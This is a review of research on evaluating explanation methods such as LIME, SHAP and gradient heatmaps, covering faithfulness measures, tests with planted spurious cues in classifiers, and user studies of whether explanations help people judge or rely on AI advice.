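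For the husky photograph, the relevant measure depends on the purpose of the explanation. Sufficiency matters to someone who wants to know whether snow can make the classifier predict "wolf", because a single patch produces a score of 0.85. Someone who plans to correct the prediction by cropping the photograph needs comprehensiveness instead, because cropping out one patch will not help.

Other researchers consider the measures themselves defective. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to measures for heatmaps and found that the measures did not capture the same notion of fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Also in 2025, Azzolin and colleagues questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal, at least for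 some networks that process graphs.

Shanklin and colleagues answer that the reliability of a measure is a separate matter from whether it measures the right thing. This is correct, but it also means that choosing the right thing to measure does not make a measure reliable. In the collar example, every number is exact and only the purpose can settle the ranking. On a real photograph, a fill-in that leaves the snow recognisable would make the comprehensiveness of "both patches" almost zero, and no purpose could justify that result. A measure therefore has to be accurate before anyone debates whether it suits the use.

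A paper from Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, tries to secure this by restricting the tests. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions for a stated family of changes. *Agreement* requires the change in output that the attribution predicts to be within a tolerance ξ of the change that actually occurs:

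|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the observed change and Δ̂ is the predicted change. *Validity* requires that the model has trained on changes of this kind, or that its training explicitly prepared it for them. Steerling-8B meets this requirement for masked words because it was trained to fill them in. By this standard, most tests that blank out parts of an input are invalid for an ordinary classifier, whatever their scores.

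The validity condition addresses unfamiliar inputs but does not settle the choice of claim. Suppose a classifier had trained on photographs with any combination of regions masked, and responded to the snow and the collar as before. The attribution 0, 0 and 0.05 would exactly predict the effect of removing any single region. It would be wrong by 0.80 for the removal of both patches, even though that input would be just as familiar to the classifier. Whether the attribution counts as faithful would still depend on whether someone chose to include pairs in the stated family.

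The condition is also hard to apply to a classifier that already exists. Its owner could train it further on masked photographs, but the extra training might change how much it relies on the snow, and the test would then measure the retrained classifier.

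## Testing explanations on classifiers with a planted cue

Explanations of an ordinary classifier are hard to check because nobody knows in advance which features it uses. To test an explanation method against a known answer, researchers can add an artificial cue to the examples of one class, train a classifier, verify that it relies on the cue, and then see whether the method reveals it.

### LIME's simulated user

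The paper that introduced LIME includes an early test of this kind, on its book and DVD reviews. LIME's inventors added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation examples, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, so it was weak evidence about the label. In the test examples, it appeared in 10% of both classes and was useless. They then trained pairs of random forests, each with 30 decision trees, until the two forests were within 0.1% of each other in validation accuracy but at least 5% apart in test accuracy, so validation accuracy could not show which forest was better.

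A program simulated the user by reading the explanations of a few validation examples and marking every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It counted the predictions that depended on marked features and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, it picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the greedy method that removes one word at a time. It did best when submodular pick chose the examples.

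The program could identify the artificial features because the researchers had specified them. The test therefore shows that LIME's explanations contain enough of the spurious features to tell two classifiers apart, but not that a person would recognise those features as spurious.

### Making sure the classifier uses the cue

A planted cue is useful only if the classifier learns it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked this for every classifier. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age categories, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three cues: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue marked a single class, such as children before puberty for the tag in the hand X-rays.

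They measured reliance with a *spurious score*:

score = P( class j predicted with the cue | class j not predicted without it )

Here j is the class that the cue marked in training. If a classifier labels 200 photographs "husky" and adding snow changes 180 of those labels to "wolf", its spurious score for snow is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a classifier as faulty if its score for one of the cues was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. They left out classifiers between the two thresholds, which rely on a cue only some of the time, although many real classifiers probably belong there.

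Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, get a stronger guarantee by damaging the labels. They keep each original label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add the cue according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the cue can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

When r = 0.5, the original content of a picture does not help predict its label. A classifier that ignored the cue would therefore have a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁴ of getting at least 190 of 200 test pictures right.

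In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on images of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the label perfectly, and took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues, who include one of LIME's inventors, later trained a network on the same data and found that it could also classify the animals without the background. A heatmap over the animal might therefore have been right, even though the test would have counted it as wrong.

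A classifier can also use the absence of a cue. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, an empty top edge identifies the second class. A heatmap that highlights the empty edge is then correct, so the researchers count attribution to every place where a cue could have appeared.

### Finding a known cue

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with randomly reassigned labels and one of five cues: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, noise or a watermark. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, they computed the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell where the cue could be, and expected it to be nearly 100%.

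None of the five tested methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its heatmap in regions that covered 40% of the picture. A random heatmap would have put 40% there.

Expecting 100% is somewhat strict. High accuracy shows that the cue determines the predicted class, but the rest of the picture can still change the score slightly without changing the class. Even so, 69% is far below 100%, and someone looking at such a heatmap might not realise that the cue almost entirely determined the prediction.

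Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, but not LIME. They compared heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, they report:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
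|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: faulty classifier on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal heatmap of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: normal classifier on a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm: normal and faulty classifiers, both on a tagged X-ray | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Unknown cue: normal and faulty classifiers, both on an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

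The top row suggests that all four methods highlight the tag when the classifier relies on it. A person who suspects that the classifier relies on the tag can thus find support in the explanation of a tagged X-ray.

The methods did much worse on the blurred background. For hand X-rays, the known-cue similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, but another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of this difference is uncertain. A weaker result would make sense, because a blur has no outline and a person cannot easily tell from a highlighted region that its sharpness was the cue.

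Adebayo and colleagues also tested two explanation methods that do not produce heatmaps. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. When the concept was the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the classifier's reliance on it, but it was less reliable for the blur. The other method uses influence functions to rank training examples by their effect on one prediction. When the test picture contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training pictures for a faulty classifier contained it too. Both methods require someone to think of the cue first, either to define the concept or to choose a test picture that contains it.

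### Planted words

Text allows a cleaner test, because researchers can plant a word that never occurs in the original data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They planted three kinds of cue:

- a single word that gives away the label
- a word that gives away the label only if another special word is also present
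- two words whose order gives away the label

The researchers enlarged each dataset by 20% with artificial examples. They then checked the classifiers on a test set in which only the cue predicted the label. Classifiers trained on the mixture had to score close to 100%, and those trained on the original data had to score at chance. The classifiers passed both checks. Those trained with the cue scored at least 99.7%, and the others scored 50%.

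The researchers then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belonged to the cue. They counted the top word for the single-word cue and the top two words for the others. The table shows their results on IMDB film reviews for BERT, which is a transformer, and for an LSTM, an older design that processes a text word by word. LIME used 3,000 altered copies and replaced hidden words with a marker for unknown words.

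| Method | Network | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, length | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

LIME found single-word cues almost every time but often missed part of a two-word cue. This agrees with the earlier examples in which a linear surrogate could not represent features that matter only together. The gradient was the best of these methods on BERT but found only about half of the two-word cues on the LSTM.

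Small decisions also mattered, such as how to turn the gradient for a word into a single number. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. The "length" version in the table combines the entries without letting positive and negative ones cancel. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the entries instead, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all datasets and cues. They conclude that a method's success with a one-word cue doesn't show that it will find a more complicated one, or even that it will work on another network.

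These results come only from classifiers that use the planted words, so they do not show how often a method would highlight the same words for a classifier that ignores them.

### Varying the strength of the cue

Some newer tests vary the share of training pictures that contain the cue, which produces the intermediate cases that Adebayo and colleagues left out. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) used a small patch associated with dogs as the cue and tested on pictures of ships with the same patch. A classifier that has learned the cue is more likely to mislabel these ships as dogs. The share of attribution that fell on the patch grew with the share of training pictures that contained it.

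*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes the opposite measurement. The researchers planted a coloured block, with one colour per class, and checked whether attribution to real features fell as the classifier came to rely on the block. This attribution correlated with the classifier's accuracy on pictures without blocks, at 0.85 on a dataset of faces and 0.82 on one of everyday scenes. Both papers test their own methods, so independent tests would be more convincing. Still, an attribution that changes with the classifier's reliance on the cue is better evidence than one that only highlights the cue in a classifier known to use it.

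### False alarms

A heatmap that highlights the tag is useful only if a classifier that ignores the tag would produce a different one. In the table for hand X-rays, the normal classifiers' heatmaps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal heatmap of the tag, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty classifiers' heatmaps. A person looking at one heatmap from one classifier would have trouble using this difference.

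The difference disappeared on other data. SmoothGrad gave 0.48 for normal classifiers and 0.49 for faulty ones on knee X-rays. The plain gradient gave 0.76 for normal classifiers and 0.71 for faulty ones on dog breeds, so the heatmaps were slightly closer to the planted cue when the classifier did not rely on it.

In a well-known success for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), its heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier relied on the watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it, and designed an experiment to address this problem.

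They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In one, a pale watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. They then explained the networks' predictions on the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of LRP, but not LIME. They measured

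relative importance = (average attribution per watermark pixel) / (average attribution per pixel in the whole picture)

This was around 2 for pictures with a watermark in all three conditions, and around 1 for the same pictures without one. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the label in training or had been equally common on cats and dogs explained only 2 to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest for the networks trained without any watermarks.

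Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mainly reflect what stands out in the picture, not what the network has learned. Their evidence is strong against reading a highlighted watermark as a spurious cue, but weaker as evidence that the heatmaps are unfaithful, because a watermark can affect a network's output without being a shortcut. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half of the pictures had watermarks, so the unfamiliar mark evidently interfered with their predictions. As Clark and colleagues acknowledge, a network trained with watermarks on half of each class might use the mark to correct for the pixels it covers. In both cases, a faithful heatmap could highlight the watermark.

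Another of their results is harder to explain this way. They reversed the coding of brightness, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant light, and retrained the networks. The pictures held the same information and the networks did about equally well, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermarked area *less* importance than the same area without a watermark. For Gradient SHAP, a likely reason is the baseline. A baseline of zeros is a black picture under the usual coding but a white one under the reversed coding, and the pale watermark is close to white.

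The watermark was also a weaker cue than the ones Adebayo and colleagues used. Networks that had learned it still reached an AUC of 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label, so they were also using the animals. A stronger cue might separate the conditions better.

### When nobody suspects the cue

The last row of the table for hand X-rays concerns a person who does not know about the tag and looks only at untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if a faulty classifier's heatmaps resemble those of a normal one, nothing would alert this person to the fault. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag.

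This conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, gave similar heatmaps for the two kinds of classifier. The other methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale, so their heatmaps did differ. But that difference may be unrelated to the tag, because two normal classifiers trained from different random starting weights would also produce somewhat different heatmaps, and the table doesn't include that comparison. A person with a single classifier also has no normal one to compare it with.

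The methods that don't use heatmaps had the same limitation. TCAV's scores for the concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not reveal whether a classifier also relied on a planted cue. Adebayo and colleagues considered a variant, ACE, that finds concepts automatically by cutting pictures into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. LIME might have a similar problem, since it also depends on segmentation.

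Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations do contain information about unknown cues. They objected that SSIM values are hard to interpret. In a test on simple drawings, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, while an ideal heatmap scored 1. A value of 0.65 therefore means little unless we know what a useless heatmap would score on the same pictures.

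Their own measure replaces the person with a second classifier, which sees an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a normal network:

1. For each planted cue, train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that do not.
2. Use explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the second classifier.
3. Test it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind.

The score is the second classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means it did no better than chance. In theory, its lowest possible loss, in bits, is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. This divergence is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because the loss was hard to estimate in practice.

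Tests of Integrated Gradients used two collections of computer-drawn shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture as the cue. Accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on one collection and 0.99 to 1.00 on the other. On the second collection, it was at least 0.98 even for pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class it marked. A person would have seen no obvious sign of the problem in these heatmaps.

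This answers a different question from the one Adebayo and colleagues asked. The second classifier learned from thousands of explanations already labelled "faulty" or "normal", and the faulty ones all came from networks that relied on the same cue as in the test. A person checking a new classifier has no such collection, and anyone able to build one would already know the cue. The test does show that the cue leaves traces in the heatmaps. To better test whether the method can detect unknown cues, researchers could train the second classifier on explanations from networks that rely on stripes and test it on explanations from networks that rely on squares.

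*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes another method that uses information missing from a single heatmap. The method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attribution over a whole dataset, and compares different models' rankings with permutation tests. Users do not have to guess the cue in advance, but they need other models for comparison.

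### A study of 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could detect the faulty classifiers. About half of their 200 participants had trained a machine learning model before. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, either alone or with explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious cues.

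These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Faulty classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Faulty classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the faulty classifier with any of the methods. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2.

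The explanations were of some use to the unwarned participants. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating was one point lower for the faulty classifier than for the normal one, while with predictions alone it was the same for both. For TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by a point and left the gap unchanged. The warned TCAV group may therefore have rejected the faulty classifier partly because the warning made them more suspicious in general.

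A one-point gap between medians is also weak evidence by itself. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty classifier one point higher than the normal one, even though they saw no explanations that could have misled them.

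## Whether explanations help people judge a classifier

People use explanations to choose the better of two classifiers, predict what a classifier will do with a new input, notice when it is wrong, or make decisions with its advice. An explanation can help with one of these tasks but not another. For example, someone who learns that a classifier identifies a rare bird by its beak may be able to predict the classifier's answers without knowing whether they are right.

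### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues set people the task of choosing a classifier, using the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. One was the classifier that had learned to rely on words such as "Posting". They trained another of the same type on a cleaned version of the posts, from which they had removed many features that would not carry over to other texts. The cleaned version lowered accuracy on held-out posts but raised it on the web pages:

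| Classifier | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would choose the worse classifier.

The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker read six posts with both classifiers' explanations side by side, at most six words per explanation, and then picked the classifier that would do better in the real world. The explanations came from LIME or from the greedy method that removes one word at a time, and the posts were chosen at random or by submodular pick. A hundred workers took part in each of the four combinations.

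Workers usually chose the cleaned classifier in all four conditions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better when submodular pick had chosen the posts.

The experiment had no group that chose without explanations, so it does not measure how much the explanations helped. Ribeiro and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing the problem. But the side-by-side comparison made the task easier than it would normally be. The workers knew they had to pick one of two classifiers, while someone who has trained only the original has no cleaned version to compare it with. The 200 people who rated dog-breed classifiers had no such comparison, and their results were much less clear. Workers who chose the better newsgroup classifier still chose one that was wrong on nearly a third of the web pages.

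### Improving the worse classifier by deleting words

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to repair the worse classifier. Each worker read explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words.

Ten workers took part in the first round, which produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of these, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed, but accuracy on those pages still improved, and it improved more when submodular pick chose the posts. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes.

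With submodular pick, the workers removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 when the posts were chosen at random. They also largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of the workers selected 174 of the 200 words, and all of them selected 68.

This experiment shows that people without training in machine learning can clean a classifier quickly. It is less clear how much LIME contributed, because no group worked without explanations. A list of the most frequent words in the posts would also have contained "Posting", and people might have crossed it out from that list too.

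Text is an unusually easy case, because anyone can read "Posting" in an explanation and a developer can delete it. Snow in a photograph is harder to handle because it isn't labeled and can't be removed from the training data by deleting a word.

Spurious words can be harder to spot than "Posting". If the Christian posts came from a month when their writers were arguing about one sermon, the word "sermon" would predict the label far better in that collection than elsewhere. But it would look like a good reason to classify a post as Christian, so few workers would delete it.

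### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands how a classifier works should be able to predict its output, including its mistakes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people do this. Their subjects were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers in all.

In one kind of test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the new inputs again. In the other kind, they saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted what the model would do with an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

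Two features of the design make it stricter than most earlier tests. Students saw no explanations for the inputs on which they had to predict the model's output, so the explanations could not reveal that output. The model was also right on only half the inputs, so a student who always gave the correct label would match its output only half the time.

Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods on two kinds of data, film reviews and records of people whose income the model had to classify as above or below $50,000. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the income records by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20. On film reviews it raised accuracy by 1.0 point, with an interval from about −9 to 11. None of the other four methods had a clear effect on either kind of data alone, but one of them, which shows a similar known example, helped with altered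 inputs when the researchers combined the two kinds.

The result for income records is encouraging but not conclusive. If none of the methods worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time. The interval for film reviews is wide, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a useful effect there.

One of the film reviews shows how LIME can fail at this task. The model rated it positive, and LIME assigned five words in the review weights below 0.04 each, on top of a constant of 0.91. Three of those words, "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", were replaced in the altered version. LIME's surrogate would still have predicted a score above 0.8, but the model rated the altered version negative. After seeing explanations from the various methods, the students got this item right in only 7 of 13 attempts.

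The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME got the highest average rating for film reviews, 4.78, although it had barely improved the students' own predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students did better with the explanations they rated more highly. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps people judge a classifier.

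### Noticing a model's mistakes

These modest results might reflect LIME's errors in approximating the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues avoided that problem by showing people the model itself. They recruited 3,800 people for four online experiments on predicting apartment prices in New York. The model was a linear regression with either two or eight features. Some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices.

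The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Yet people in all groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had accepted the model's price.

Two of the apartments were unusual, and the model priced them too high. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. The coefficients showed exactly where the excess came from, yet participants who could see them corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

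Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout of the apartment. Two further experiments support this:

- In one, 1,000 participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. The coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes.
- In the other, some of the 800 participants read a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and it made no significant difference whether they could see the coefficients. Without the message, the coefficients again did harm.

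The coefficients were the model, so they were perfectly faithful, yet people still missed the mistake. This is good evidence that faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. But the harm may not carry over to heatmaps. A heatmap over the snow draws attention to the unusual part of a husky photograph, much as the message did for the apartment, whereas a list of coefficients competes with the unusual part for attention. The experiments also used members of the public and only a few unusual apartments.

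### Following good advice and overriding bad advice

*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Sixteen of them reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which can improve even if people get no better at recognising bad advice. For a choice between two classes,

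accuracy = p · F + (1 − p) · O

Here p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, F is how often people follow right advice, and O is how often they override wrong advice. Suppose an explanation only makes people more compliant, so that they follow right and wrong advice more often by the same amount t. F rises by t, O falls by t, and accuracy changes by

(2p − 1) · t

If the advice is right 75% of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 2.5 points, even though they are no better at spotting mistakes.

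*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which this seems to have happened. The researchers asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, a language model, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for 75% of them. One group of 60 saw only the overall advice. Another also saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the car's specifications. The other two groups saw the same two versions with written explanations added.

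| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 points for people who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the separate assessments. Mishra and colleagues count this as an increase in appropriate reliance, because every correct decision meant either following right advice or overriding wrong advice. But in both comparisons, the whole gain came from people following right advice more often, and they did not override wrong advice more often.

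The gain is also statistically fragile, since it was significant in a one-sided test for improvement (p = 0.025), but the two-sided confidence interval just reaches no effect. All four groups scored below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice. About two thirds of their overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Another limitation is that people saw the advice before giving their own answer. Someone who agreed with the model may have followed it or may have reached the same conclusion independently. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed avoided this problem by asking for an answer both before and after the advice. Researchers can then compute two more informative measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people who start out wrong switch to the right answer when the advice is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people who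 start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

Following a classifier's advice more often improves people's accuracy only if the advice is right more than half the time. A classifier that identifies wolves by snow is wrong about every husky photographed in snow. An explanation that made people follow it 5 percentage points more often on those photographs would lower their accuracy there by 5 points, even if it raised their accuracy on the whole collection.

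Bad advice can mislead even experts. In a 2023 JAMA trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians received advice from AI that the researchers had deliberately biased with respect to age, obesity and other factors. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on language models and urological images, reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly.

### Separating the prediction from its explanation

When people do better with explained advice than with no advice, the improvement may come from the advice alone. To separate the effects of the advice and the explanation, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. The students answered, saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation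 was either text written by a language model or a heatmap made by covering small squares of the puzzle and recording how the score changed.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, while the explanation only made them more confident. The researchers found no sign that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, but such an effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 27.

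A larger follow-up experiment had 100 students in five groups. Those without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Results did not differ significantly between students who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the probabilities of the possible answers. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

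Specialists reading medical images showed a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and SmoothGrad heatmaps. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The neurosurgeons worked under the three conditions one after another, so practice may explain part of either increase.

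Mishra and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that reach similar conclusions. One found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. The other covered 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. These averages combine many kinds of explanation and task, so a particular method could still help in a particular setting.

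### Heatmaps compared with other explanations

A heatmap may also be less useful than simply showing people the most similar pictures from the training data. Nguyen (2021) compared the two in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. On ImageNet photographs, heatmaps were no more effective than similar pictures. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who worked with the AI and its heatmaps did worse than the AI alone.

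People often lower the accuracy of a good classifier by overriding it, with or without a heatmap, so the comparison with the AI alone does not show that the heatmaps caused the drop. It is still a poor result for a method that should help people decide when to override. Nguyen also found that automatic measures of heatmap quality correlated poorly with how well people and AI performed together. A heatmap that scores well on a deletion curve, for instance, may not be useful to people.

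In one study in the medical imaging review, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change to get a different prediction. The counterfactual images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not clinicians, and trust and satisfaction are the kind of impressions that did not predict performance in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The review also includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly, but those ratings are impressions too.

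### When explanations have helped

Some studies do report clear benefits, and whether people ever receive wrong advice helps explain why results differ. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit for remote diagnosis, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so an explanation that made people accept everything would also do well.

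An experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite offers more persuasive evidence, because it used feature-importance explanations, the family to which LIME belongs, and measured how people responded to both right and wrong advice. The explanations helped, since people adopted right advice more often and were neither better nor worse at overriding wrong advice.

The form of the explanation can matter too. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people whether a tutor's reply to a student was effective praise. Advice from GPT-4, a language model, was right 80% of the time. When the advice was wrong and the tutors saw only GPT-4's verdict, they decided wrongly in 66% of cases, compared with 75% when they also saw written reasons and 65% when they saw the relevant words highlighted instead. Across all participants, written reasons significantly increased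 overreliance, but highlighting did not.

Neither form of explanation improved accuracy, and both made people noticeably slower. GPT-4 chose the highlighted words rather than having them computed from its behaviour, so they may not have reflected how it reached its verdict. Without any advice, people were wrong slightly more than half the time about the replies used to measure overreliance, so not every error counted as overreliance came from the AI.

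The strongest favourable result comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that 60% of these answers were correct.

| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
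| With an explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations followed its right answers more often and also corrected more of its wrong ones. Agreeing with the AI more often cannot explain the extra corrections. These students were the only group to do better than the AI alone, though they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The accuracy result is convincing for such small groups. The correction result is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying error.

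It is hard to say why explanations worked here and not on the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues point out that LSAT questions and explanations are both verbal, while a puzzle solver has to translate words into shapes. But the experiments also used different AI models, explanations and students.

Another possible reason is that a reader can check a written argument against the question and find the step that fails. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim for themselves than on whether they get an explanation. A heatmap shows where to look but gives no argument to check, so the person must already know that whatever is there, such as snow, is a bad reason for the prediction.

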